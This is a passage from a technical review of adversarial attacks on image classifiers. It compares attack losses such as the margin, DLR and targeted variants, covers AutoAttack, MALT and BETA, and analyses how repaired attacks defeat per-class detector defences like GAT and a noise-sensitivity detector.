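| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

MultiTargeted is stronger on both CIFAR-10 models by about half a percentage point. PGD did not close this small gap with more restarts, as its results had levelled off. On four CIFAR-10 models, one restart per class did better than hundreds of restarts of ordinary PGD. Apparently, for some images, optimizing the untargeted margin leads to an error from very few starting points.

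The choice of attack also changed a comparison between defences. Under ordinary PGD, an ImageNet network with added "denoising" blocks looked more robust than the standard version, but under MultiTargeted the two looked equally robust. Both networks had been trained against attacks with randomly chosen targets. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising network had fewer reachable wrong classes, which is when the margin most often fails.

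The ordinary attack does better on MNIST. Suppose only one of the nine wrong classes is reachable, and a run reaches it from half of all starting points, whether it climbs the margin or that class's lead. At least one of nine runs on the margin then succeeds 99.8% of the time. A multi-targeted attack with one run per class uses eight of its runs on unreachable classes and succeeds 50% of the time. Random restarts help more than changing the target when a single class's lead has many local maxima.

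The evidence from MNIST supports this explanation. Gowal and colleagues collected the gradients of each logit at a hundred random points within the perturbation budget. In a nearly linear model, these gradients all point in a few directions. The CIFAR-10 models came close to this pattern, but the large MNIST models did not. A much smaller MNIST model was more nearly linear, and MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on it, reducing accuracy to 73.56%, compared with 74.13% for PGD using the same amount of computation. On a larger MNIST model that they had also trained themselves, PGD was stronger, reducing accuracy to 91.98%, compared with 92.96% for MultiTargeted. They also constructed two-dimensional cases with linear classifiers and a non-convex allowed set, where slightly shifting the input changes which attack is more likely to succeed.

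A tester with enough compute can run both. Gowal and colleagues added the margin as a tenth loss beside the nine leads, which took about 11% more computation. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, this lowered accuracy by only another 0.02 points.

### When the gradient itself misleads

In a deep network, the ranking of the wrong classes can change during a run. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) tracked which class ranked tenth for each image and found that it often changed in the first few steps, then settled. When the highest-scoring wrong class changes, the margin's gradient changes abruptly, and the pixel changes made so far may not suit the new class. A fixed target avoids this, but if the tester picks targets by their scores at the original image, that ranking may be out of date within a few steps.

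Smoothing the maximum removes the abrupt change but not the difficulty. The usual smooth version of the margin is

s_μ = (1/μ) · log Σ_(i≠y) e^(μ(z_i − z_y))

and it exceeds the true margin by at most log(K − 1)/μ. For large μ it is almost the margin, valley included. For μ = 1, cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^(s_1)), so the smoothed margin ranks inputs exactly as cross-entropy does and can again place a failure above a success. Robey and colleagues use this smoothing in a version of adversarial training, to weight the perturbations for different classes. They describe it as a lower bound on the margin, but it is never below the margin.

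A second problem can arise even with a single wrong class. The margin's gradient has two parts, one that raises the wrong logit and one that lowers the true logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) calls the gradient imbalanced when one part outweighs the other and sends the attack in a poor direction. For example, let δ range from −2 to 2 and let the wrong logit be −δ. Let the true logit be 1 − 2δ for δ between −0.25 and 0.25, and constant on either side. At δ = 0, the wrong logit rises to the left at rate 1, but the true logit falls to the right at rate 2, so the margin rises to the right. The attack moves right until the margin peaks at δ = 0.25, having risen only from −1 to −0.75, and gets stuck there. It never reaches δ = −2, where the wrong logit is 2 and the true logit is 1.5, so the model misclassifies the input.

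Running one attack per wrong class doesn't fix this, because the example has only one wrong class, and the margin is already that class's logit minus the true class's. Maximizing the wrong class's logit alone does find the error. A random start also finds it if it falls to the left of −0.25, which happens 44% of the time. The example doesn't meet the linearity condition in Gowal and colleagues' theorem. *Imbalanced Gradients* proposes attacks for such cases that split the margin into its two terms.

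Rounding is a third problem. As with defensive distillation, the cross-entropy gradient of a very confident classifier can round to exactly zero, which stops the attack from moving. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a CIFAR-10 defence from 2019, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's answers, was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

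### AutoAttack and a loss without a scale

Croce and Hein wanted a loss whose value, like the classifier's decision, does not change when every logit shifts by the same amount or grows by the same factor. The untargeted margin ignores shifts but grows with the scale of the logits. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by another difference between logits:

L_DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_(π1) − z_(π3))

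Here π1 is the class with the highest logit and π3 the class with the third highest. The denominator is positive except in a three-way tie for first place, so the loss has the same sign as the margin, and zero still separates errors from correct answers. When the classifier is correct, the loss lies between −1 and 0. Logits of (5, 4, 1), with the true class first, give a loss of −1/4, and multiplying them all by 100 doesn't change it.

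The denominator lets the attack waste perturbation on lowering the logit of a class that is irrelevant to success. If the logits move from (5, 4, 1) to (5, 4, −3), the loss rises from −0.25 to −0.125, although the second class is no closer to overtaking the first. Croce and Hein chose the denominator deliberately, to favour inputs at which one wrong class is close to the true class and the others have lower logits. The loss is still maximised at a misclassified input whenever one exists.

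The targeted form aims at a class t:

L_DLR,t = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(π1) − (z_(π3) + z_(π4))/2)

The denominator has to change because the original one would be identical to the numerator whenever the true class ranked first and t ranked third. The loss would then equal −1 regardless of the logits' values, and its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth logits in the denominator prevents this.

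Croce and Hein paired the loss with APGD, which starts with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it returns to the input with the highest loss so far, so a loss that scores a failed attack above a successful one can send the search back to the failed one.

On 43 models with defences against ℓ∞ attacks, APGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with DLR. The gap between cross-entropy and the margin is wider than the few points typical of plain classifiers, probably because several of these defences interfere with gradients. On individual models, the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so DLR's advantage is mainly that its worst failures are smaller. Under ℓ2, the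 losses differed little.

AutoAttack, which became the standard test of robustness, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

- APGD on cross-entropy, without a target.
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- FAB, a minimum-distortion attack, aimed at nine classes in the same way.
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

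*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) also describes a version of AutoAttack that needs less compute, in which DLR and FAB are untargeted. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one or two cases, depending on the version, and more than ten points lower for 13 models. Nine targets cover every wrong class when there are ten classes, but less than 1% of them when there are a thousand.

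### Different losses for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues arrive at one run per class from the theory of adversarial training. This training is usually formulated as a zero-sum game in which an attacker picks the perturbation that maximises the classification error and a defender picks the network weights that minimise it. Because the error has no useful gradient, most implementations use cross-entropy for both players instead. Robey and colleagues argue that this substitution is sound for the defender but not for the attacker.

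Their argument is that cross-entropy suits the defender but not the attacker, because cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the yes-or-no error. If the defender brings average cross-entropy down to 0.069, the error rate can be at most about 10%. If the attacker pushes average cross-entropy up to 2, the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't guarantee that the model makes any errors. The defender should therefore minimise an upper bound on the error, while the attacker needs a quantity whose increase forces the error up. The two players then have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

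The attack BETA (for "best targeted attack") looks for the perturbation that gives any wrong class the largest lead over the correct class. It splits this maximisation into one smooth problem per wrong class, maximises each class's lead separately, and returns the perturbation with the largest lead. In training, the defender then minimises cross-entropy on that perturbed input.

They illustrate the point with a linear classifier that has two inputs and three classes. The attack may move the original point by (η₁, η₂), up to a distance of 0.8, and the logits are 1 − η₂ for the true class and −η₁ and η₁ for the others. Cross-entropy is highest at η = (0, 0.8), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and the classifier is still right. Gradient ascent leads there from any starting point, so restarts don't help. Maximizing the third class's logit minus the true class's gives η = (0.57, 0.57), with logits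 of about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), which is an error. The ordinary margin also finds an error from nearly any start, whether η₁ is initially positive or negative. The example is therefore evidence against using cross-entropy as the attack loss, but it doesn't show that each wrong class needs a separate run.

Gowal and colleagues show that gradient ascent reaches the maximum when the model is linear. Robey and colleagues present their result, given earlier, as an extension of this theorem to all networks, but it guarantees something different, namely that the margin is a consistent loss for any network. Neither result ensures that a run on a deep network reaches the maximum.

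On nine CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy under BETA was only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack. BETA used 30 steps per class and a standard optimiser, and ran about five times faster. APGD on the targeted DLR loss, also with 30 steps, matched BETA or beat it by up to 0.13 points on every model. When the attack targets each class separately, dividing the lead by another difference between logits, as DLR does, appears to have little effect on models like these.

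The results for training are more mixed. Robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines. For a network trained with ten-step PGD, accuracy under APGD fell from 44.36% at the best checkpoint to 42.62% at the end. With ten-step BETA, it fell from 44.32% to 44.12%. BETA largely removed the decline but did not raise the peak. It also has to compute a perturbation for every wrong class, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the additional computation.

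### Aiming at class centres

For some defences, a targeted goal is easier to define than the untargeted one. Pang and colleagues proposed such a defence in 2020, in which each class i has a fixed centre μ_i. The network turns an image x into a list of numbers, g(x), called features, and the classifier outputs the class whose centre is nearest to g(x). In testing, the negative distances −‖g(x) − μ_i‖ served as logits for softmax and cross-entropy.

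Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest of these logits was usually near 0 and the others near −200. A wrong class then has a probability of about e^(−200), so cross-entropy has little or no gradient. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. They took this drop as a sign that the original attack had not been working well, and looked for a loss closer to the classifier's decision rule.

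Their final attack did not use softmax. For each wrong class i, it moved the features towards that class's centre by minimising ‖g(x′) − μ_i‖², and it kept any adversarial example that succeeded. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031. The attack changed both the loss and the choice of target, so the fall from 18% does not measure the benefit of targeting alone. Tramèr and colleagues leave open, as an exercise for readers, whether PGD on the logit margin could also bring accuracy towards zero.

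The squared distance to the target centre is not a consistent loss. Suppose the true centre is at (0, 0) and the target centre is at (10, 0). Features at (4.9, 0) are 5.1 from the target and 4.9 from the true centre, so the classifier is right. Features at (5.1, 8) are about 9.4 from the target and 9.5 from the true centre, so it is wrong. The first point still scores better for the attack because it is closer to the target. This flaw stops mattering once the attack can get close to the target centre, since no other centre is then nearer. The very low final accuracy suggests that the attack could nearly always get that close.

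Comparing the distances to the two centres would remove the flaw. The difference ‖g(x′) − μ_y‖² − ‖g(x′) − μ_i‖² is positive exactly when the target centre is nearer than the true one. The ‖g(x′)‖² terms cancel, leaving a linear function of the features.

### Choosing fewer targets

Running the attack once per wrong class is practical when there are ten classes. ImageNet has 1,000, so taking 100 steps towards each wrong class would require 199,800 forward and backward passes per image. AutoAttack targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits at the original image. In the second one-number example, that rule would rank the hopeless class first.

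Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, choose targets by how far the attack would have to move the input. Their score divides the gap between the two logits by the rate at which the attack can close it:

d_t = (z_y − z_t) / ‖∇(z_t − z_y)‖₂

In a linear model, d_t is exactly the ℓ2 distance to the nearest point where the logits of class t and the true class are equal. In the example, d_t is 1/0.5 = 2 for class 1 and 1.5/2 = 0.75 for class 2, so the attack targets class 2 first. MALT computes d_t for the hundred wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs APGD with the targeted DLR loss on the nine with the smallest d_t.

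The method assumes that gradients change little within the perturbation budget. Melamed and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks whose data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. On real image models, they measured small gradient changes along random directions and larger ones along adversarial directions. They derive the score for ℓ2 distance but test the attack under ℓ∞, where the exact formula for a linear model would divide by the gradient's ℓ1 norm. The score is therefore only an estimate, though computing it for all thousand ImageNet classes gave the same robust accuracy as computing it for a hundred.

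MALT matched or slightly beat AutoAttack on all nine models in the main comparison. On five ImageNet models, robust accuracy under MALT was 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack, or one to three of the 5,000 test images. On four CIFAR-100 models, it was 0 to 0.07 points lower, or at most seven of 10,000 images. On two of the ImageNet images where MALT succeeded and AutoAttack failed, the successful target classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

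MALT's larger benefit is speed, since it takes 1,900 passes per image and the full AutoAttack takes 9,727. In practice it ran about five times faster on ImageNet and three and a half times faster on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack can skip its later stages on more images. AutoAttack's nine APGD runs take only 1,800 of its passes, slightly fewer than MALT, so the time saved comes from dropping the other three attacks.

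Results from Al-Najjar and Jelasity help to separate the two effects. They ran targeted APGD alone, with AutoAttack's way of choosing targets, on two of the same CIFAR-100 models. It left robust accuracies of 38.81% and 42.70%, compared with 38.79% and 42.66% for MALT. The differences of two and four images mean little because they come from separate runs of randomised attacks. On CIFAR-100, at least, most of the speed-up was available without changing how targets are chosen. The choice may matter more on ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes, but the published comparison does not isolate its effect.

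Al-Najjar and Jelasity try to avoid using targets. Their variant A uses cross-entropy for APGD's initial gradient and untargeted DLR afterwards. The initial gradient matters because APGD's first step is 2ε long. Under ℓ∞, a step of that length takes every pixel to one of its limits, so the first gradient alone determines where the rest of the search begins. The cross-entropy gradient depends on all the wrong classes at that point, and DLR then concentrates on the strongest. In the second one-number example, a first step on cross-entropy followed by the margin would raise the success rate of one random start from 40% to 68%.

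Variant A+ adds a few steps before the DLR phase. Each step takes the class currently ranked tenth as the target and maximises the negative of the targeted DLR loss, until the ranking settles. This objective rewards a higher score for the true class, the opposite of what an attack needs, so any benefit must come from the starting point these steps give the DLR phase.

The table gives results for four models of the same architecture under ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. Times are for the whole test. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

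| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 68.27% | 44.06% | 37.43% |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 66.21% | 39.59% | 32.52% |
| Variant A | 67.67% | 65.11% | 39.00% | 31.44% |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 64.72% | 38.94% | 31.40% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 64.02% | 38.81% | 31.28% |
| Time, variant A+ | 275 s | 742 s | 215 s | 648 s |
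| Time, targeted DLR | 1,938 s | 4,965 s | 1,241 s | 3,294 s |

On these models, variant A+ closes between two thirds and nine tenths of the gap between untargeted and targeted DLR, in a fifth to a seventh of the time. Across all twelve models that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested, robust accuracy was 0.01 to 0.70 points higher under A+ than under the targeted attack. The reverse order, DLR then cross-entropy, was weaker than untargeted DLR alone on every model where they tried it. Cross-entropy alone trails DLR by about 2 points on the datasets with ten classes and by 4.5 to 5 points on those with a hundred or more, which is consistent with the ambiguous band being wider when there are more classes.

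A hybrid suits attacks that must run many times, as in training. For a final measurement on ten classes, running the full set of targets takes a few thousand seconds at most on models of this size, and it still finds errors that the hybrid misses. The evidence for both MALT and the hybrids comes from robustly trained models without detectors, where any wrong class counts as a success. Against a defence with one detector per class, the choice of target also determines which detector the attack has to fool.

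## A defence with one detector per class, and the loss that wasted its budget

Some defences check an image for tampering as well as classifying it, so an attacker needs a wrong answer that also passes the check. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2019) proposed such a defence in *GAT* (generative adversarial training, presented at ICLR 2020), with a separate detector for each class. Tramèr and colleagues drew their principle about losses from this defence. They thought its inventors "seemed to have done everything right", and at first expected it to resist their attacks.

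### Training the detectors

For K classes the defence has K detectors. Detector k is a neural network that takes an image and computes one score, h_k(x), which the sigmoid function σ turns into a probability between 0 and 1. A high score means that the image looks like an unaltered member of class k. Training uses clean images of class k, for which the probability should be near 1, and images from the other classes, for which it should be near 0. PGD first alters each image from another class, within the perturbation budget, to make h_k as high as it can. Detector k's training minimises

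E_(x in class k) [ −log σ(h_k(x)) ] + E_(x in other classes) [ max_(‖δ‖≤ε) −log(1 − σ(h_k(x + δ))) ]

where E is an average over the training images. Only the second term includes an attack. Nothing in the objective keeps h_k high when someone perturbs an image that really belongs to class k. An earlier title of the paper, *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, refers to this imbalance.

For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues started from an ordinarily trained classifier with 95.01% accuracy. They fine-tuned the part that computes the logit for class k into detector k, using 40-step PGD attacks at ε = 8/255.

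They then attacked each detector separately and estimated how often a random clean image of class k scores higher than a random altered image from another class. The ten results ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. Stronger attacks made little difference. Going from 20 PGD steps to 500 lowered the first detector's result from 0.922 to 0.920. These attacks used the score h_k itself as the loss, which is sound for a single detector because a higher score brings the image closer to acceptance. The loss caused problems only when several detectors worked together.

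### Two ways to classify and reject

Yin and colleagues built two classifiers from the same detectors. One of them, the integrated classifier, adds an ordinary base classifier with logits z_i. If the base classifier outputs class k, the defence checks only detector k. It accepts the answer if h_k(x) is at least a threshold τ, and rejects the image otherwise.

The generative classifier needs no base classifier. It outputs the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is below τ. It is called generative because e^(h_k(x)) is interpreted as proportional to the probability of seeing image x among the images of class k. If the constant of proportionality is the same for every class, and all classes are equally common, then by Bayes' rule the class with the highest score is the most probable one.

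An attack on the integrated classifier succeeds if the base classifier outputs some wrong class j and h_j is at least τ. An attack on the generative classifier succeeds if the highest score belongs to a wrong class and is at least τ. Rejecting an altered image counts as correct, so robust accuracy is the share of images for which the attack finds no altered version that the defence accepts and misclassifies.

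### The defenders' own losses

Yin and colleagues designed an adaptive attack for each classifier. They minimise their losses, so the signs here are reversed. For the integrated classifier, the attack maximises

L = max_(i≠y) z_i − z_y while the base classifier outputs the true class y

L = max_(i≠y) h_i once it outputs any other class

The first line is the untargeted margin. It isn't enough by itself: on MNIST, the integrated defence detected every adversarial example that came from attacking the base classifier alone. For the generative classifier, the attack maximises the detector term throughout:

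L = max_(i≠y) h_i

Yin and colleagues first tried a single formula adapted from Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack on detectors. The adapted attack tended to stall with the detector scores still far below the threshold, and the two-part loss they settled on was much more effective.

### Pushing the wrong detector

The integrated loss can fail after the attack has fooled the base classifier. Suppose there are three classes, 0, 1 and 2, where class 0 is the true one, and the threshold is 0. The base classifier outputs class 1, detector 1 scores −2 and detector 2 scores 1.5. The defence rejects the image because detector 1's score is below the threshold. The loss equals the higher of the two scores, 1.5, so its gradient points towards raising the score of detector 2, which the defence does not check.

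If the attack raises detector 2 to 2.5 and leaves detector 1 at −2, the loss rises from 1.5 to 2.5, but the defence still rejects the image. Raising detector 1 to 0.5 instead would have succeeded, but the loss would have stayed at 1.5, lower than for the failed attack.

Tramèr and colleagues call this loss wasteful because, as they describe it, it maximizes the scores of all the detectors when only one matters. Their printed formula, like the one in the defence paper, takes only the highest score, so each step targets a single detector. The step is entirely wasted when that detector belongs to a class other than the one the base classifier outputs. Summing the scores would instead have divided every step among nine detectors on CIFAR-10.

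The attack can still escape this position by chance. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations that raise a detector's score tend to add visible features of its class. As detector 2's score rises, the image may start to look enough like class 2 that the base classifier switches to it. The attack then succeeds, because detector 2 already accepts the image. Such switches may explain some of the original attack's successes.

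### A loss without the true class

The generative classifier's loss has no term for the true class. Suppose the detectors score (3, 1, 0), with the true class first. The defence classifies the input correctly, and the loss is 1. If a perturbation adds 2 to every score, the scores become (5, 3, 2) and the loss rises to 3, but the true class still leads by 2. Tramèr and colleagues point out that maximizing this loss may fail even with no limit on the perturbation, because all the scores can keep rising together.

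An attack can also succeed without raising the loss. Lowering the true class's score from 3 to 0.5 gives (0.5, 1, 0). The defence then outputs class 1 and, with a threshold of 0, accepts the answer, but the loss is still 1. Lowering the true class's score may be the easier way to fool the classifier, because training did nothing to keep a detector's score high on altered images of its own class.

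The omission matters more when the threshold τ is low. The defence then accepts nearly everything, so the difficult part of the attack is to overtake the true class. When τ is high, the difficult part is to get any wrong-class detector above it, and the original loss measures progress towards that. Yin and colleagues' experiments fit this account. The researchers also tried cross-entropy and the margin on the detector scores, and considered the highest wrong-class score the most effective loss. But they report in an appendix that on CIFAR-10 the other two losses did better when the threshold was low enough for the defence to accept more than 90% of clean images. Anyone using the defence would probably choose a threshold in that range, since a higher one would reject at least a tenth of clean images.

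The paper's main comparison with earlier detectors used the same loss. Yin and colleagues reported that an attacker needed an average ℓ2 distortion of 1.5 to evade generative detection on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.1 for the best earlier method. They measured this with a minimum-distortion attack whose loss combined the highest wrong-class score with a penalty on squared distance. The search checked each input against the real condition for success, so the distances are for genuine adversarial examples. They may still be larger than necessary, because the loss can use distortion to raise all the scores together.

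### Fixing the target

The first repair that Tramèr and colleagues considered for the integrated classifier was to follow the base classifier's current answer. Once the base classifier outputs a wrong class, the attack maximises the score of that class's detector:

L = h_f(x′)(x′), where f(x′) is the class that the base classifier outputs for x′

In the earlier example, the gradient now points towards a higher score for detector 1, the one that the defence checks.

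This loss can still waste perturbation if the base classifier's answer changes during the attack. Suppose the attack has raised detector 1's score from −2 to −0.2, and the next step changes the answer from class 1 to class 2. Detector 2 scores −2.5, so the attack now has to raise it from far below the threshold. The changes that raised detector 1's score still use up part of the budget, although detector 1 no longer matters. Another step may change the answer back to class 1, and the attack then returns to raising detector 1's score.

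Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by choosing one target class t for the whole run. Their loss first raises the target's lead over every other class, M_t, and then the target's detector score:

M_t = z_t − max_(i≠t) z_i

L = M_t while M_t < κ

L = h_t once M_t ≥ κ

The target has to overtake all the other classes here, not just the true class as in MultiTargeted, because the base classifier's prediction determines which detector the defence checks. The small positive constant κ makes the prediction less likely to change back at the next step. A larger lead would not help, because the defence does not use the base classifier's confidence.

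If another wrong class overtakes the target, the loss goes back to raising the target's lead. The attack may need several steps to restore that lead, but it doesn't switch to a different detector. However, a run may target a class that the attack can't reach within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues therefore repeated the attack for every wrong class, with 100 PGD steps each, and kept the best adversarial example.

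For the generative classifier, they used the same two-part loss with detector scores in place of logits, so that M_t = h_t − max_(i≠t) h_i. With class 1 as the target, changing the scores from (3, 1, 0) to (5, 3, 2) leaves M_t at −2, while changing them to (0.5, 1, 0) instead raises it to 0.5. Once the target leads by κ, the attack raises h_t to get it above the rejection threshold.

### Results on CIFAR-10

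Tramèr and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 detectors that Yin and colleagues had released, under ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. They set the false-positive rate to 5%, which presumably means that the defence rejected 5% of clean images. (Yin and colleagues use the term the other way round, for adversarial images that the defence accepts.)

| Classifier | Robust accuracy under the original attack | Robust accuracy under the repaired attack |
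|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

The repair reversed the comparison with ordinary adversarial training. In Yin and colleagues' tests at the same budget, an adversarially trained softmax classifier had a robust accuracy of about 47%. The generative classifier scored 55% before the repair and 37% after it. The 47% comes from only 20 steps of PGD, so a stronger attack would probably lower it too. However, Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that the generative classifier is less robust than an adversarially trained one.

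The integrated classifier is still the weaker of the two, as it was in the original tests. Its base classifier had ordinary training, so fooling it probably takes only a small part of the budget and leaves the rest for fooling one detector. The attack only has to raise that detector's output above the threshold. Against the generative classifier, it also has to raise that output above the output of the true class's detector.

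Besides using a different loss, the repaired attack took 900 gradient steps per image, compared with 20 in Yin and colleagues' published classification results, and targeted each wrong class in turn. The extra computation was probably not the main cause of the drop, because the individual detectors had given almost the same results at 20 and 500 steps. But Tramèr and colleagues report no test that changes only the loss or only the number of runs, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

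They also raised the number of steps to 200 and used ten random restarts, but this reduced accuracy by only about another 1%. This suggests that the repaired attack was already close to what its loss could achieve, though it doesn't rule out a better loss. Tramèr and colleagues thought a much larger drop unlikely, partly because the detectors are simple networks with nothing that would obviously make their gradients unreliable. Perturbations that raise the detectors' scores also look like the target class, as happens with other robust models. Still, the defence has no proof of robustness, and they leave open whether someone could reduce its accuracy further, especially that of the generative classifier.

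### A drop in value at the switch

The repaired loss can also fall when the attack advances. Let κ be 0.1, and suppose the target class leads by 0.09 while its detector scores −3. The loss is 0.09. If the next step raises the lead to 0.11, the formula switches to the detector score and the loss falls to −3. That step is progress, because the target now leads by enough for the attack to start working on the detector.

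With a threshold of 0, this drop rarely gives a failure a higher loss than a success. Every accepted error in the target class has a loss of at least 0, and every failure has a loss below 0.1, so the two overlap only between 0 and 0.1. A lower threshold widens the overlap. For generative detection on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues list a threshold of −5, which they chose so that the defence would accept 95% of clean images. Suppose one altered image gives the target a lead of 0.2 and a detector score of −4. The defence accepts this error, and the loss is −4. Another gives the target a lead of 0.09 and a score of −6. The defence rejects it, but its loss is higher, at 0.09.

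Within some budgets, there may be no image that gives the target both a score above 0.1 and a lead of κ. A perfect optimiser would then look for a lead just below 0.1, whatever the detector score. It might return an image that the defence rejects, even though the budget allowed a misclassified image that the defence would accept.

PGD is largely unaffected by this problem because it never compares the loss at two inputs. It uses only the gradient at the current input, which points towards a larger lead when the lead is below κ and towards a higher detector score when the lead is above κ. Adding 1,000 to the detector part of the formula would turn the drop into a large rise without changing any of PGD's steps. The loss can also be written as one formula without the drop.

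The drop in loss from 0.09 to −3 at the switch can do more harm to attacks that compare loss values. After the switch, the input just before it still has the highest loss so far. APGD would return to that input when it next halves its step size and lose its progress on the detector, unless the loss had risen above 0.09 by then. Square Attack also compares loss values, so it could reject the step that crosses the switch.

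Even with PGD, the tester has to record success separately from the loss. Suppose the threshold is 0, κ is 0.1, the target leads by 0.15 and its detector scores 0.3, so the defence accepts the error. Because the lead is above κ, the next step raises the detector score to 0.8, but it might also lower the lead by 0.2, to −0.05. The base classifier then outputs another class, and the attack may no longer succeed. This κ protects against small drops in the lead, but not against one of 0.2.

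A tester should therefore run the complete defence after every step and save any misclassified input that the defence accepts, even if the predicted class isn't t. For the integrated classifier, this means checking the base classifier's prediction and then the detector for that class.

### The defenders' revision and a later classifier

Yin and colleagues revised *GAT* in August and October 2022, more than two years after the repaired attack. In a footnote to the October abstract, they refer readers to Tramèr and colleagues for a "thorough evaluation" of the method. But they keep the two original losses and the original CIFAR-10 results, and still describe the two-part loss as the most effective attack on integrated detection. The October revision adds no rebuttal or new attack.

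In their conference abstract, Yin and colleagues promised a "performance guarantee" against attackers with a limited budget. They dropped that phrase from the revised abstract but still describe a method that can withstand such attackers. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the generative classifier withstands the repaired attack on 37% of test images, and the integrated classifier on 11%.

In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (December 2022) described the original generative classifier more directly, as ten times larger than a robust softmax classifier and much worse in performance. Yin's new version uses smaller detectors, so that all ten together are about as large as the softmax model. It has no rejection threshold, and it adds an adjustable constant to each detector's score in case the constants of proportionality differ between classes. On CIFAR-10, this adjustment raised clean accuracy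 only from 88.12% to 88.15%.

Yin also proposes training each detector on altered images of its own class. Tramèr and colleagues had suggested much the same in 2020, after noticing that the original training left the true class's detector unprotected.

Yin reports a robust accuracy of 72.27% for the new generative classifier and 70.17% for the softmax classifier under ℓ2 attacks with ε = 0.5. On clean images the softmax classifier is more accurate, at 90.83% compared with 88.12%. The generative classifier's advantage under attack grows as the test budget increases.

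The attack behind these figures includes only part of the 2020 repair, although Yin credits the attack to Tramèr and colleagues. For each wrong class k, it tries to maximise h_k, without the term for the target's lead, and then returns the highest-scoring of the nine results. This is equivalent to maximising max_(i≠y) h_i, the original loss. The separate runs make the maximum easier to find, but even a perfect optimiser could still return a perturbation that fails.

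The final selection can also discard a successful adversarial image. Suppose the run for class 1 ends with scores of (5, 3, 2) for classes 0, 1 and 2, and the run for class 2 ends with (1, 0, 2). The attack keeps the image from the class 1 run because its target score of 3 is higher than 2. The classifier labels that image correctly but would have misclassified the discarded one.

The 72.27% figure may therefore be too high by more than the two points that separate the classifiers. On the original generative classifier, the complete repair lowered robust accuracy by 18 points, though with different detectors and a different norm. The growing advantage at larger budgets is also hard to interpret, because a larger budget gives this attack more room to raise wrong-class scores without overtaking the true class. The softmax figure may also be too high, since Yin attacked that model with PGD on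 cross-entropy. A tester who wanted to settle which classifier is more robust would have to attack both by raising each wrong class's lead over the true class, and keep every error found along the way.

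## Fooling a classifier and a detector together

The per-class detectors don't use the base classifier's confidence, but some detectors treat unusual confidence as a sign of tampering. These other detectors can reject an image if the attack pushes the margin too high.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector with this property, although they designed it to measure sensitivity to noise. They expected random noise to undo part of an adversarial change but to leave the logits of a natural image much as they were. Let c be the class that the classifier outputs for an image x, right or wrong. For every other class i, the detector adds random noise δ to x many times and computes how much class i gains on class c, on average:

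D_i(x) = E_δ[ (z_i(x + δ) − z_c(x + δ)) − (z_i(x) − z_c(x)) ]

The detector rejects the image x if D_i(x) exceeds a threshold for any class i. (It first standardises D_i by its mean and spread on clean images, which doesn't affect the argument below.) On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, it flagged 99.1% of images that PGD altered and 0.2% of clean ones.

### Two ways to fail the same test

Tramèr and colleagues rearranged the statistic into two parts:

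D_i(x) = S_i + C_i

S_i = E_δ[ z_i(x + δ) − z_c(x + δ) ]

C_i = z_c(x) − z_i(x)

The first part, S_i, measures sensitivity to noise and is high when noise often moves the classifier from class c to class i. The second, C_i, measures confidence and is the lead of class c without noise. An adversarial image passes only if the sum is small for every i. The table gives made-up values for a single class i and a threshold of 2.

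| Image | Lead of class c without noise (C_i) | Average lead of class c with noise (−S_i) | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| From PGD | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| From a minimum-distortion attack | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |

The PGD image fails because the classifier is so confident in its answer. Noise doesn't come close to changing that answer, but it reduces a very large lead by a third, and the statistic includes this ten-logit drop. A minimum-distortion attack stops just past the boundary, so C_i is tiny. Noise then moves most copies of the image back across the boundary, so S_i is large.

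Measurements by Roth and colleagues fit this account. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD images lay an average ℓ2 distance of 0.37 from the nearest decision boundary, compared with 0.27 for natural images. On the same network, the detector also flagged 91.6% of images from Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, while wrongly flagging 4.8% of clean images.

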